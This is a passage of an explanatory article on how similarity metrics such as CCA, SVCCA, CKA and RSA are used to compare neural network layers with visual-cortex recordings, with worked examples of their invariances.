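# Comparing artificial neural networks with the mammalian visual cortex: how the choice of similarity metric shapes the answer

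## Visual areas, network layers and what is being compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in successive layers. It learns the strengths of the connections between units by training on examples. The visual cortex is the part of a mammal's brain surface that processes signals from the eyes. To compare the two, researchers show the same images to a network and to an animal or person, record the responses, and compute a number for how similar they are, called a similarity metric. The correspondence between network and brain under a given metric is called model-brain alignment. This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

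The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that counted well over 30 methods in use for measuring similarity. They do not all measure the same thing, and a network can look very much like the brain under one and much less so under another.

### The visual areas

In monkeys and humans, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas along the back and underside of the brain. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to area V1, then to V2, V4 and finally the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews the evidence for this order. The wiring between areas follows a repeating pattern that shows which direction leads up the chain, and each area starts to respond roughly 10 milliseconds after the one before it. By about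 100 milliseconds after an image appears, much of IT shows activity that differs from image to image.

Neurons in successive visual areas respond to different features. V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation in a small patch of the visual field (the neuron's receptive field). *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises physiological findings that some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and that IT neurons pool over larger regions and respond to more complex shapes. DiCarlo and colleagues describe an IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, and those images had no obvious feature in common. Most IT neurons are about as unspecific, so the researchers reject the idea that IT is a collection of detectors for particular objects, such as chairs or faces. Yet a simple weighted sum of the responses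 of a few hundred IT neurons identifies objects well, even when the objects move or change size. This is largely why the field compares whole populations of neurons rather than single neurons.

Much recent work uses mice, whose visual areas have different names. The Allen Institute, which produced the most widely used mouse recordings, calls the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) VISp. The higher areas around it are named for their positions: LM (lateromedial), AL (anterolateral), RL (rostrolateral), PM (posteromedial) and AM (anteromedial), also written VISlm, VISal and so on. Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, recorded from all six areas and two areas of the thalamus. They found that the areas form a hierarchy, with V1 at the bottom of the cortical areas and PM and AM at the top. Across the eight areas, an area's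 anatomical rank correlated at 0.95 with how late its neurons first fired and at 0.97 with the size of their receptive fields.

The mouse hierarchy is shallower and less clearly ordered than the primate one. The anatomical scores of LM and RL were statistically indistinguishable. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) arranged neurons by the similarity of their responses and found much the same arrangement in VISp as in all five higher areas. The areas may also form parallel branches. *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams* sorts AL, RL, AM and PM into a dorsal group, and LI and POR/P into a ventral one. Matching network layers to mouse areas therefore means comparing the layers with areas that differ rather little from each other.

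### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode next to a neuron records these directly, at 20,000 samples a second or more, and researchers usually measure the response by counting the spikes in a short window after the image appears. Software then assigns each spike to a neuron, sometimes incorrectly. Some studies skip this step and use "multi-unit sites", which combine the spikes of the few neurons near one electrode.

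In calcium imaging, experimenters breed mice whose neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and film the tissue through a microscope, typically at 1 to 30 frames a second. The method can record many cells, and the Allen Institute's survey, described in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, covered over 63,000 neurons. But the glow measures spikes only indirectly. In *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe how the calcium signal smooths spikes over time and distorts their number. They found that the selectivity of single neurons differed between calcium imaging and electrophysiology data.

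*Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 recorded by electrode, in the same five mouse visual areas and with the same stimuli. The neurons' preferred stimuli agreed across methods. However, a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responding neurons appeared more selective in the imaging data, partly because a burst of spikes makes a neuron glow disproportionately brightly. So recordings of the same brain area differ by method even before a network is compared with them.

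The main tool for studying humans is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and blood flow blurs their activity in space and time. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes simultaneous recordings in monkeys indicating that the signal follows an area's inputs and internal processing more closely than the spikes it sends onward. In some cases, the blood response was undiminished even where there was no spiking. Scores against human fMRI and monkey electrode recordings therefore compare a network with different quantities, even when both are labelled "IT".

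### Layers and units in a network

A convolutional network, the type used in most of the classic comparisons, slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, and a unit is one filter at one position. A layer that applies 64 filters at 56 × 56 positions has 200,704 units. The next layer applies its own filters to that output, so later units depend on larger areas of the image and respond to more complicated patterns. The last few layers usually drop the spatial grid, and each of their units depends on the entire image.

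A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer updates each token with information from all the others. It is much less clear in a transformer what should count as a "neuron". In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) treated every number in every token as a neuron, then kept 2,000 of the most active. A common design with 197 tokens of 768 numbers each has 151,296 such candidates per layer. Other researchers average over the tokens or keep a single summary token. This choice is made before the metric is applied and can affect the result.

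### From images to a score

*How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the comparison procedure. Researchers run all the images through one layer of the network and record the responses in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. They make a second table from the brain's responses, again with one row per image, but with one column per neuron, site or voxel. These two response matrices have the same rows but different columns, and the metric turns the pair into one number.

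Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) generated 1,960 images for *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. The images covered seven categories of seven objects each, with 40 pictures of every object at random positions, sizes and angles on random backgrounds. Two macaques saw each image about 47 times, for a tenth of a second each time, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The response matrix for IT is therefore 1,960 × 168. The next-to-last layer of one of their networks gives a 1,960 × 4,096 matrix, and no column in the IT matrix has an obvious counterpart there.

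The 47 repetitions compensate for variation in a cortical neuron's spike count from one showing of an image to the next. This variation is roughly Poisson, so the variance is about equal to the mean. If a neuron averages 10 spikes, its count on any one trial will typically differ from that average by about 3. The mean of 47 trials will typically differ from it by about half a spike.

Some noise survives the averaging, and no model can predict it. The noise ceiling is the best score that a perfect model could reach given what remains. *AVID* (2026), an fMRI dataset with two responses to each stimulus, estimates the ceiling point by point on the cortex. The variance between responses to the same stimulus gives the noise variance E, and subtracting E from the total variance gives the signal variance S. Averaging two responses halves the noise, so the ceiling, as a percentage of the variance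 in the averaged data, is

NC = 100 × S / (S + E/2).

With n independent repetitions, the 2 becomes n. If signal and noise are equally strong, the ceiling is 50% for one trial, 67% for two and 98% for 47. A simpler approach is to split the repetitions into two halves and correlate them. Estimating the ceiling matters because a model that captures 20% of the variance may be poor or may be as good as the data allow, as Kazemian (2025) explains in the Stanford lecture *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*. The ceiling can be low in human fMRI. *BrainJanus* (2026) puts the highest correlation that any model could reach with one set of voxel responses below 0.65.

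Another kind of ceiling is how well one animal's brain matches another's. This is arguably the fairer standard for a model, but measuring it requires choosing a similarity metric, so the ceiling alone cannot show which metric to use.

Researchers usually repeat the calculation for every layer and every area, and credit the network with its best layer's score. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) did this for a range of vision models and brain responses to street scenes. The top score, a correlation of 0.098, came from layer 8 of a vision transformer. This is a small correlation, but the lower estimate of the ceiling was only 0.193, so the model reached 51% of it. That percentage slightly overstates the match, since the paper estimates that it corresponds to about a fifth of the reliable variance. Picking the best layer also overstates the match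 unless the researcher picks it on one set of images and scores it on another, because the highest of a dozen noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

### Principal components

Most disagreements between metrics arise because they weight directions in a system's responses differently. A plot of two units' responses shows what a direction is. Each image is a dot, with unit 1's response on the horizontal axis and unit 2's on the vertical. If the two responses tend to rise and fall together, the dots form a tilted ellipse. Its long axis is the first principal component, and the perpendicular short axis is the second.

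If each unit's responses have a variance of 1 and the two correlate at 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the long axis and 0.2 along the short axis, so the first component holds 90% of the total. With 168 recording sites, the cloud of dots lies in 168 dimensions, but the procedure is the same. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

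A component with little variance can still matter. The short axis in this example is the difference between the two units, which might be the only thing that separates cats from dogs, or might be mostly noise. We cannot determine which from the variance alone.

### Three things "aligned" can mean

The question "is this network aligned with the visual cortex?" could be about information, about geometry or about the tuning of single units.

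The information question is whether the responses of one system can be computed from those of the other. It is only interesting if the allowed computations are restricted, usually to weighted sums of units. DiCarlo and colleagues point out that the ventral stream creates no information about the image and only puts what the retina supplied into a more usable form. An arbitrarily powerful decoder could therefore predict IT from the raw pixels as well as from anything else. Williams stresses that the answer also depends on direction, since a network may predict the brain well while the brain predicts the network badly.

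The geometry question is whether both systems arrange the images in the same way, so that two images close together in one are also close together in the other. This relation is symmetric. The tuning question is stricter still. It is whether individual units in one system have counterparts in the other that respond most strongly to the same images.

The ellipse shows how a network can match the brain in one of these respects but not in another. A network with two units could copy the brain's two units but stretch the short axis threefold. The variance along that axis would rise from 0.2 to 1.8, turning the ellipse into a circle. Weighted sums can undo the stretch, so the network would still carry all of the brain's information, but the geometry would change because images that differed only along the short axis would be three times as far apart. A second network could instead rotate the ellipse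 by 45 degrees without changing its shape. Every distance between images would stay the same, but the tuning would no longer match unit for unit. One of the network's units would follow what the brain's two units have in common and correlate with each of them at about 0.95. The other would follow their difference and correlate at about 0.32 with one and −0.32 with the other, so it would have no close counterpart in the brain.

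The strictest test is not necessarily the best one. Kazemian notes that most brain areas, including IT, do not contain exactly the same units in different individuals. A network that fails a strict unit-by-unit test against one monkey's IT may therefore do no worse than another monkey's IT would.

### What the answers are for

These comparisons are most often used to rank networks as models of the brain, as the public leaderboard Brain-Score does. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) describes such networks as having become, by far, the leading scientific models of primate object recognition. The early evidence for this did not depend on a single metric. Cadieu and colleagues found that the networks that classified objects best also came closest to IT's geometry and best predicted responses at individual IT sites. But they were comparing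 deep networks with much weaker predecessors, and metrics that agree when models differ that much may disagree when the models are more evenly matched. Their study also left open whether the networks and the brain work by similar mechanisms.

Researchers also use the scores to infer what the cortex is optimised for. If two networks differ only in their training task and one matches IT better, that is some evidence that IT was shaped by pressures similar to that network's task. This inference depends entirely on which network scores higher, so a metric that ranks them the other way would support the opposite conclusion.

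The most ambitious use of these comparisons is to argue that brains and machines converge on the same representations because there are few good ways to represent the visual world. Some AI-safety writers care about this because brain-like concepts might make AI systems easier to interpret. Showing only that a network predicts brain responses well is weak evidence for convergence, because a large network can encode what the brain encodes along with much that the brain does not.

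## What a metric ignores: permutations, rotations and invertible linear maps

In the ellipse example, one network's responses were a stretched version of the brain's, and the other's were a rotated version. Whether either difference lowers a score depends on the metric's invariances. A metric is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a representation leaves the score unchanged. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the whole methodological debate about these metrics as a debate about invariance. Nobody has an outside standard for the right similarity score, so researchers argue about which differences should count.

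### Four classes of transformation

The mildest transformation is a permutation, which changes only the order of the units. The order of neurons in a recording is arbitrary, so nearly every metric is invariant to permutations.

An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the response space. The new units are mixtures of the old ones, but every distance and angle between stimuli stays the same. Permutations are a special case, since swapping two units reflects the plot across its diagonal. If X is a response matrix with one row per stimulus, then XXᵀ is the table of dot products between stimuli, where a dot product multiplies two response patterns unit by unit and adds up the results. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) relies on the standard result that two matrices of the same size have the same table exactly when an orthogonal transformation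 turns one into the other. A metric with this invariance can therefore depend on anything in the table, but not on how single units are tuned.

An invertible linear transformation replaces X with XA, where A is any square matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it does not preserve distances, angles or the amount of variance in each direction. It does preserve the set of response profiles that weighted sums of the units can produce. Every such transformation amounts to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) therefore point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a metric invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of single units is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. Such a metric cannot measure the geometry of the responses.

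The widest class contains every invertible map, linear or not. Under these maps the only thing that survives is which stimuli produce different responses.

Multiplying all responses by one number and adding a constant to a unit's responses both fall outside this nesting. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, tabulate the invariances of several dozen metrics. Most are unaffected by the multiplication, and many are unaffected by the added constant. Researchers usually remove the constant by subtracting each unit's mean, a step called centring.

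### Four stimuli and two units

Suppose two units respond to four stimuli, A, B, C and D. The first unit's responses are x1 = (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are x2 = (1, −1, 1, −1). The stimuli form the corners of a square when x1 is plotted against x2. Each vector has a mean of zero and a dot product of 4 with itself, and the dot product between the two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

Multiplying the second unit's values by ten gives (10, −10, 10, −10). The scores from linear regression and canonical correlation analysis (CCA, explained below) both stay at 1, because dividing by ten recovers the original values.

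Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) falls. To compute it, add up the squared dot products between the units of one system and the units of the other, then normalise by the same sum for each system with itself. Between the systems, the sum is 4² + 40² = 1,616. Within the original it is 4² + 4² = 32, and within the stretched version it is 4² + 400² = 160,016. The score is

1,616 / √(32 × 160,016) = 0.71.

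RSA (representational similarity analysis) correlates the two systems' distances between stimuli. For the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the squared distances are 4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4 in the original and 400, 4, 404, 404, 4, 400 after the stretch. Subtract the means, 5.33 and 269.33. The products of the paired deviations then add up to 1,077, and the squared deviations to 21.3 and 211,221. The Pearson correlation is

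1,077 / √(21.3 × 211,221) = 0.51.

The score drops because A was equally far from B and C before the stretch, but is much closer to C than to B afterwards. A rank correlation, the typical choice in RSA, would instead give 0.87 for the same distances.

Rotating the original square by 45 degrees gives the new units (x1 − x2)/√2 = (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0) and (x1 + x2)/√2 = (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). The distances have not changed, and all four metrics give 1. But pairing each old unit with one new unit and averaging the correlations gives 0.71. The dot product of x1 with its partner is 2.83, and each has length 2, so their correlation is 2.83/4 = 0.71. The second pair has the same correlation.

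This one-to-one correlation stays at 1 under the stretch because a correlation does not depend on the scale of each unit. The metrics cannot be put in a single order from strict to lenient, since the one that is strictest about tuning does not change under a stretch that greatly lowers the RSA and CKA scores.

Multiplying the second unit's response to each stimulus by the first unit's is a nonlinear transformation. It changes the second unit to (1, −1, −1, 1), swapping its responses to C and D. Multiplying again recovers the original responses, x2, but no weighted sum of the new units can, because x2 has a dot product of zero with both of them.

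| Metric | Units reordered | Rotated by 45° | Second unit stretched tenfold | C and D exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one unit correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 |
| RSA (Pearson, squared distances) | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

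The last row, mutual information, is the limiting case. It measures how much one system's response reduces our uncertainty about the other's. Four equally likely stimuli with four distinct responses give 2 bits, and no invertible map changes that. A single unit that responded 1, 2, 3 and 4 would also score 2 bits, as would the raw pixels. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information because some networks are invertible from end to end. In those networks, the mutual information between any two layers equals the information in the input, so the score could not distinguish the first layer from the last.

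*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) treats similarity as dependent on what the system reading the representations can compute. Two representations may differ for a reader that can only rotate them but be identical for one that can compute anything. On this view, choosing a metric means choosing a reader, and for a brain area the natural candidate is the next area, limited to the computations it can perform.

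### CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

CCA dates from the 1930s. It looks for a weighted sum of network units and a weighted sum of neurons that correlate as highly as possible across stimuli. It then looks for a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller system has no directions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

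1. Centre each unit's responses.
2. Whiten each system: rescale its principal components so that all of them have the same variance.
3. Tabulate the correlations between the whitened directions of one system and those of the other.
4. Rotate both systems until this table is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The diagonal entries are the canonical correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, from highest to lowest.

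In symbols, with Σ for a table of variances and covariances, steps 2 to 4 are the singular value decomposition

Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2) = U Λ Vᵀ,

where Λ holds the canonical correlations. Mean CCA is their average, and some studies average their squares instead.

The invariance comes from whitening. An invertible linear transformation can change the ellipse that the stimuli form, but whitening turns any such ellipse into the same circle. After whitening, the original and transformed versions can differ only by a rotation, which step 4 removes. In the four-stimulus example, whitening divides the stretched unit's responses by ten.

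Because CCA ignores invertible linear maps, a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the first principal component. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem by comparing a layer of 50 dimensions with two layers of 200. Both larger layers contain the original 50 dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in one layer and useful in the other. CCA gives both comparisons the same score.

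Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first runs a principal component analysis on each system and keeps the largest components that together account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations. Some evidence suggests that the small components can often be dropped. In one 512-unit layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), the top 25 directions found by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512.

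Because of the truncation, SVCCA is not exactly invariant to invertible linear maps. After the tenfold stretch, the second unit holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA discards the first unit. If we then compare the stretched system with a system whose only unit responds like x1, plain CCA gives 1 but SVCCA gives 0. Before the stretch, both gave 1. The result also depends on how the cut-off is defined. The appendix by Raghu and colleagues adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, not variances. By that rule the second unit holds only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both units.

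Morcos and colleagues took a different route. They followed networks through training and found that many canonical correlations with the final representation were still changing long after accuracy had levelled off. They concluded that these directions were probably noise. Their projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original responses. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction's response profile across stimuli, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the profile of unit j, then

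αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|, and the score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

Comparing the stretched system with the one in which C and D are exchanged shows what the weights do. The two systems share only x1, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and mean CCA is 0.5. With weights from the stretched system, x1 gets a weight of 2 and x2 a weight of 20, and the score is 2/22, or about 0.09. With weights from the other system, both directions get a weight of 2 and the score is 0.5. Researchers therefore have to state which system supplied the weights.

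Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring the dot products and the correlations in this formula turns it into the R² of a linear regression. In the same comparison, the regression explains 4/404 of the stretched system's variance, or about 1%, but half of the other system's variance when the stretched system is the predictor. Linear regression is therefore invariant to invertible linear transformations of the predicting system, but not of the system being predicted. The earlier table doesn't show this because a perfect prediction stays perfect however much we stretch its target.

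Morcos and colleagues tested the measures on synthetic pairs of 200-unit systems that shared some signal dimensions and had weaker noise in the rest. As the proportion of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated how much the systems had in common. SVCCA did better, and the weighted version was largely unaffected.

### When units outnumber stimuli

Kornblith and colleagues proved a more serious consequence of full invariance. Let X and Y be response matrices with n stimuli and p units, both of rank n. Having rank n means that no stimulus's response pattern is a weighted sum of the others', which is possible only if p is at least n. If a metric s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

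To prove this, we add p − n rows to X, which has n rows of length p. The new rows are independent and at right angles to the existing ones, so the result is a square, invertible matrix X′. We construct Y′ from Y in the same way. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Because the metric is invariant to invertible linear maps, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

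In the proof, Z can be a brain with any number of neurons, because only the network layers need to be wide. Every full-rank layer with at least as many units as there are stimuli gets the same score against that brain, whether the layer comes from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator.

Centring lowers the threshold by one, so three units are enough for four stimuli. If a third unit, x3 = (1, −1, −1, 1), is added to the original pair, a weighted sum of the three can match any four responses that average zero. For example, (3, 0, −1, −2) equals 1.5·x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3. A perfect score is uninformative here because any neuron's centred responses would produce one.

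Comparisons with brains usually have more units or neurons than images on at least one side, because an animal can view only a limited number of images. Cadieu and colleagues used 1,960 images, which with repetitions required about 92,000 presentations per animal, yet the network layer had more than twice as many units as there were images. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more units than the network had training images, and find it odd that a similarity metric should need more data than training did.

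Scores are inflated even below the threshold. If a layer's p units produce only random noise, their mean squared canonical correlation with a smaller set of neurons, measured over n images, averages p/(n − 1). For 1,000 noisy units and 1,960 images, that is 0.51. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, warns that canonical correlations tend to rise with the number of variables, so they cannot be used to choose between models of different sizes. This warning applies to network layers, which differ in size by orders of magnitude.

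### Ways around the theorem

The theorem covers every metric that is exactly invariant to invertible linear maps, so any method that gives informative scores in this regime must give up that invariance. Truncation, for example, makes CCA usable again by reducing each system to fewer components than there are stimuli. But it selects components by their variance, so stretching a representation can change which components it keeps, and therefore the score.

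Regularisation is more gradual. Whitening divides by the variance in each direction, and when there are more units than stimuli, some directions have no variance. As *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024) explains, regularised CCA adds a small constant κ to the variance in every direction so that the inverse exists. Directions with much more variance than κ are whitened almost fully, while those with much less stay small.

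Kornblith and colleagues showed that one normalised form of this method connects CCA with linear CKA. Each direction gets a weight of λ/(λ + κ), where λ is its sum of squared responses. In the four-stimulus example, λ is 4 for both units before the stretch, and 4 and 400 after it. The score is 1 when κ is 0, 0.95 when κ is 4 and 0.72 when κ is 400, and it approaches linear CKA's 0.71 as κ grows further. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) uses partial whitening to cover a similar range, from full linear invariance to rotation invariance only. This version also satisfies the triangle inequality, which makes it a true distance metric.

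The third option is to fit the linear map on some stimuli and score it on others. If there are fewer units than training stimuli, ordinary regression gives the same held-out predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the units, and the theorem does not apply. With more units than training stimuli, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, so there must be a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is to keep the weights small, which makes the predictions depend on how the units are scaled.

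Suppose we train on stimulus A alone, where both units and the neuron we want to predict respond with 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, which predict 0 for both B and C. After the tenfold stretch, the smallest weights are 1/101 and 10/101, which predict −0.98 for B and 0.98 for C. These predictions are almost exactly right if the neuron follows x2, but they have the wrong sign if it follows x1. Preferring small weights therefore amounts to assuming that the neuron follows the directions in which the network's responses are largest.

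Researchers can choose the amount of regularisation by cross-validation, as *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) describes. Kornblith and colleagues argued that the right setting improves predictions on new data but makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

### Should stretching count?

The argument for ignoring invertible linear transformations is that the next layer can undo them. A layer typically first multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, the product is still XW, so the network's output is the same for every image. Raghu and colleagues didn't want such changes to affect their comparisons between layers and networks.

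In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied an invertible linear transformation to the last hidden layer of a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits, and adjusted the weights that follow to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' responses changed by 0.13 on average, and each image's list of ten nearest neighbours typically lost one or two members. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05 on average, but the lists of nearest neighbours changed by a similar amount.

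There is also a theoretical case for ignoring invertible linear maps, at least for a network's final representation. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) considers a broad family of models that includes language models and many image classifiers. Earlier work had proved that if two such models give identical output probabilities for every input, and their representations use all their dimensions, then their final representations are equal up to an invertible linear transformation. So you could not tell which version of the geometry is the true one, even from a complete record of the models' behaviour. However, two models whose output probabilities are only nearly identical, by the usual measure, KL divergence, can have representations that are far from linearly related.

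Kornblith and colleagues object that scale affects how a network trains, even if it doesn't affect the network's final function. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions with the most variance. If training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data, the solution it reaches depends on how the inputs are scaled. Rotating the inputs doesn't have this effect when the initial weights have no preferred direction.

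Their second objection is empirical. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. Distances between images depend mainly on those components and are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another. A fully invariant metric gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones.

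The first argument is about what a later layer could compute from a representation, while the second is about what a learning system is likely to do with it. The first argument is weaker for brains because neurons are noisy. If noise enters after a direction has shrunk, the next area may be unable to recover it with any weighted sum.

Some of the evidence for linear invariance supports only a weaker requirement, such as invariance to rotation. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. By projection-weighted CCA, the later layers of the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than those of the memorising networks. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference. But those two measures compare each unit with the same-numbered unit in the other network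 and are not invariant even to rotation, so the experiment does not show that a metric must also ignore stretching.

### The layer-identification test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that does not depend on settling this argument. Take two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. For each layer of the first, the most similar layer of the second should be the one in the same position. They trained ten convolutional networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each metric picked the right layer, leaving out the output layer:

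| Metric | Correct layer identified |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

Mean CCA did far worse than guessing among the nine layers, which would be right about 11% of the time. This suggests a systematic bias, probably towards wide layers, which have high canonical correlations with almost anything. The first layers of these networks had 16,384 units each, and the last ones had far fewer.

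This result did much to move the field from CCA to CKA, but it does not show that linear invariance is always a handicap. In the same paper, the researchers repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Their 12 sublayers all had the same width, and the stimuli were 75,804 tokens, many more than the number of units. Every metric did far better than chance. Mean CCA identified 85% to 95% of sublayers correctly and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer the responses came from. CCA therefore probably failed on the convolutional networks in large part because the test used too few stimuli for the number of units, which is also the main weakness of most brain data.

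The transformer results also show what this invariance discards. One step inside each sublayer multiplies every unit by its own constant. Mean CCA identified 85.3% of sublayers both before and after this step, because such rescaling cannot change its scores. Linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. Evidently, the scale of the units differed between sublayers in a way that recurred across networks, and CCA could not use this information.

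## Comparing geometries: RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

CCA gives a system's smallest component the same weight as its largest. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), linear CKA and Procrustes distance compare the arrangement of the stimuli in response space, so large components count for more. The extra weight depends on the metric, and the three can give very different results for the same pair of systems.

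### RSA step by step

RSA began as a way around a matching problem. To test a model directly against brain recordings, researchers must first decide which units correspond to which neurons or voxels. As Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, pointed out, the same difficulty arises between two people, between species, and between fMRI and electrodes. They proposed comparing the stimuli with one another inside each system first:

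1. For every pair of stimuli, compute a distance between the two response patterns.
2. Enter the distances in a square table with one row and one column per stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. With 96 stimuli, it holds 4,560 different pairs.
3. Correlate the distances in one system's table with those in the other's.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists three popular distances for the first step. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two patterns. Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance after rescaling the patterns so that the noise is equal in all directions. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across units.

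Correlation distance ignores how strong a response is overall. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance of 3.7. However, correlation distance depends on each unit's baseline. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation distance of 2, the maximum. If the third unit's baseline rises by 10, they become (1, 2, 13) and (3, 2, 11), and the correlation distance drops to 0.02, while the Euclidean distance stays at 2.8. *Representational models*, which relates RSA to other ways of analysing response patterns, concentrates on Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance partly for this reason.

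The choice of distance also affects the metric's invariances, because any change to the responses that leaves the tables the same also leaves the score the same, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Unlike Euclidean distances, correlation distances can change under a rotation, because correlation subtracts each pattern's mean across units, and a rotation can change that mean. In the four-stimulus example, both units respond to A with 1, so A's correlation with the other stimuli is undefined. After the 45-degree rotation, the responses to A are 0 and 1.41, and the correlation is defined.

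For the third step, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* orders the options by how much they assume. The strictest requires the distances themselves to match, but their size varies with the signal quality of each recording session. Cosine similarity between two tables allows for an overall scaling factor. Pearson correlation also allows for a constant offset, which helps because noise puts some distance between two measured patterns even when the true patterns are identical. A rank correlation requires only that the distances come in the same order.

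Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because fMRI may distort the underlying distances nonlinearly. But the choice between Pearson and rank correlation often matters little. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), an fMRI study of scene perception, Pearson and Spearman scores correlated at 0.99 across patches of cortex.

A model that predicts only "same category" or "different category" gives most pairs of stimuli one of two distances, so many distances are tied, and some rank correlations favour such crude models over the true one. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend Kendall's τ_A here. It takes the number of pairs of distances that the two tables order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways, and divides the result by the total number of pairs, including ties. For the tenfold stretch in the four-stimulus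 example, the Spearman correlation is 0.87 but τ_A is 0.53. That is the highest score the original table can get, even against itself, because 7 of its 15 pairs of distances are tied.

### A deep network and IT

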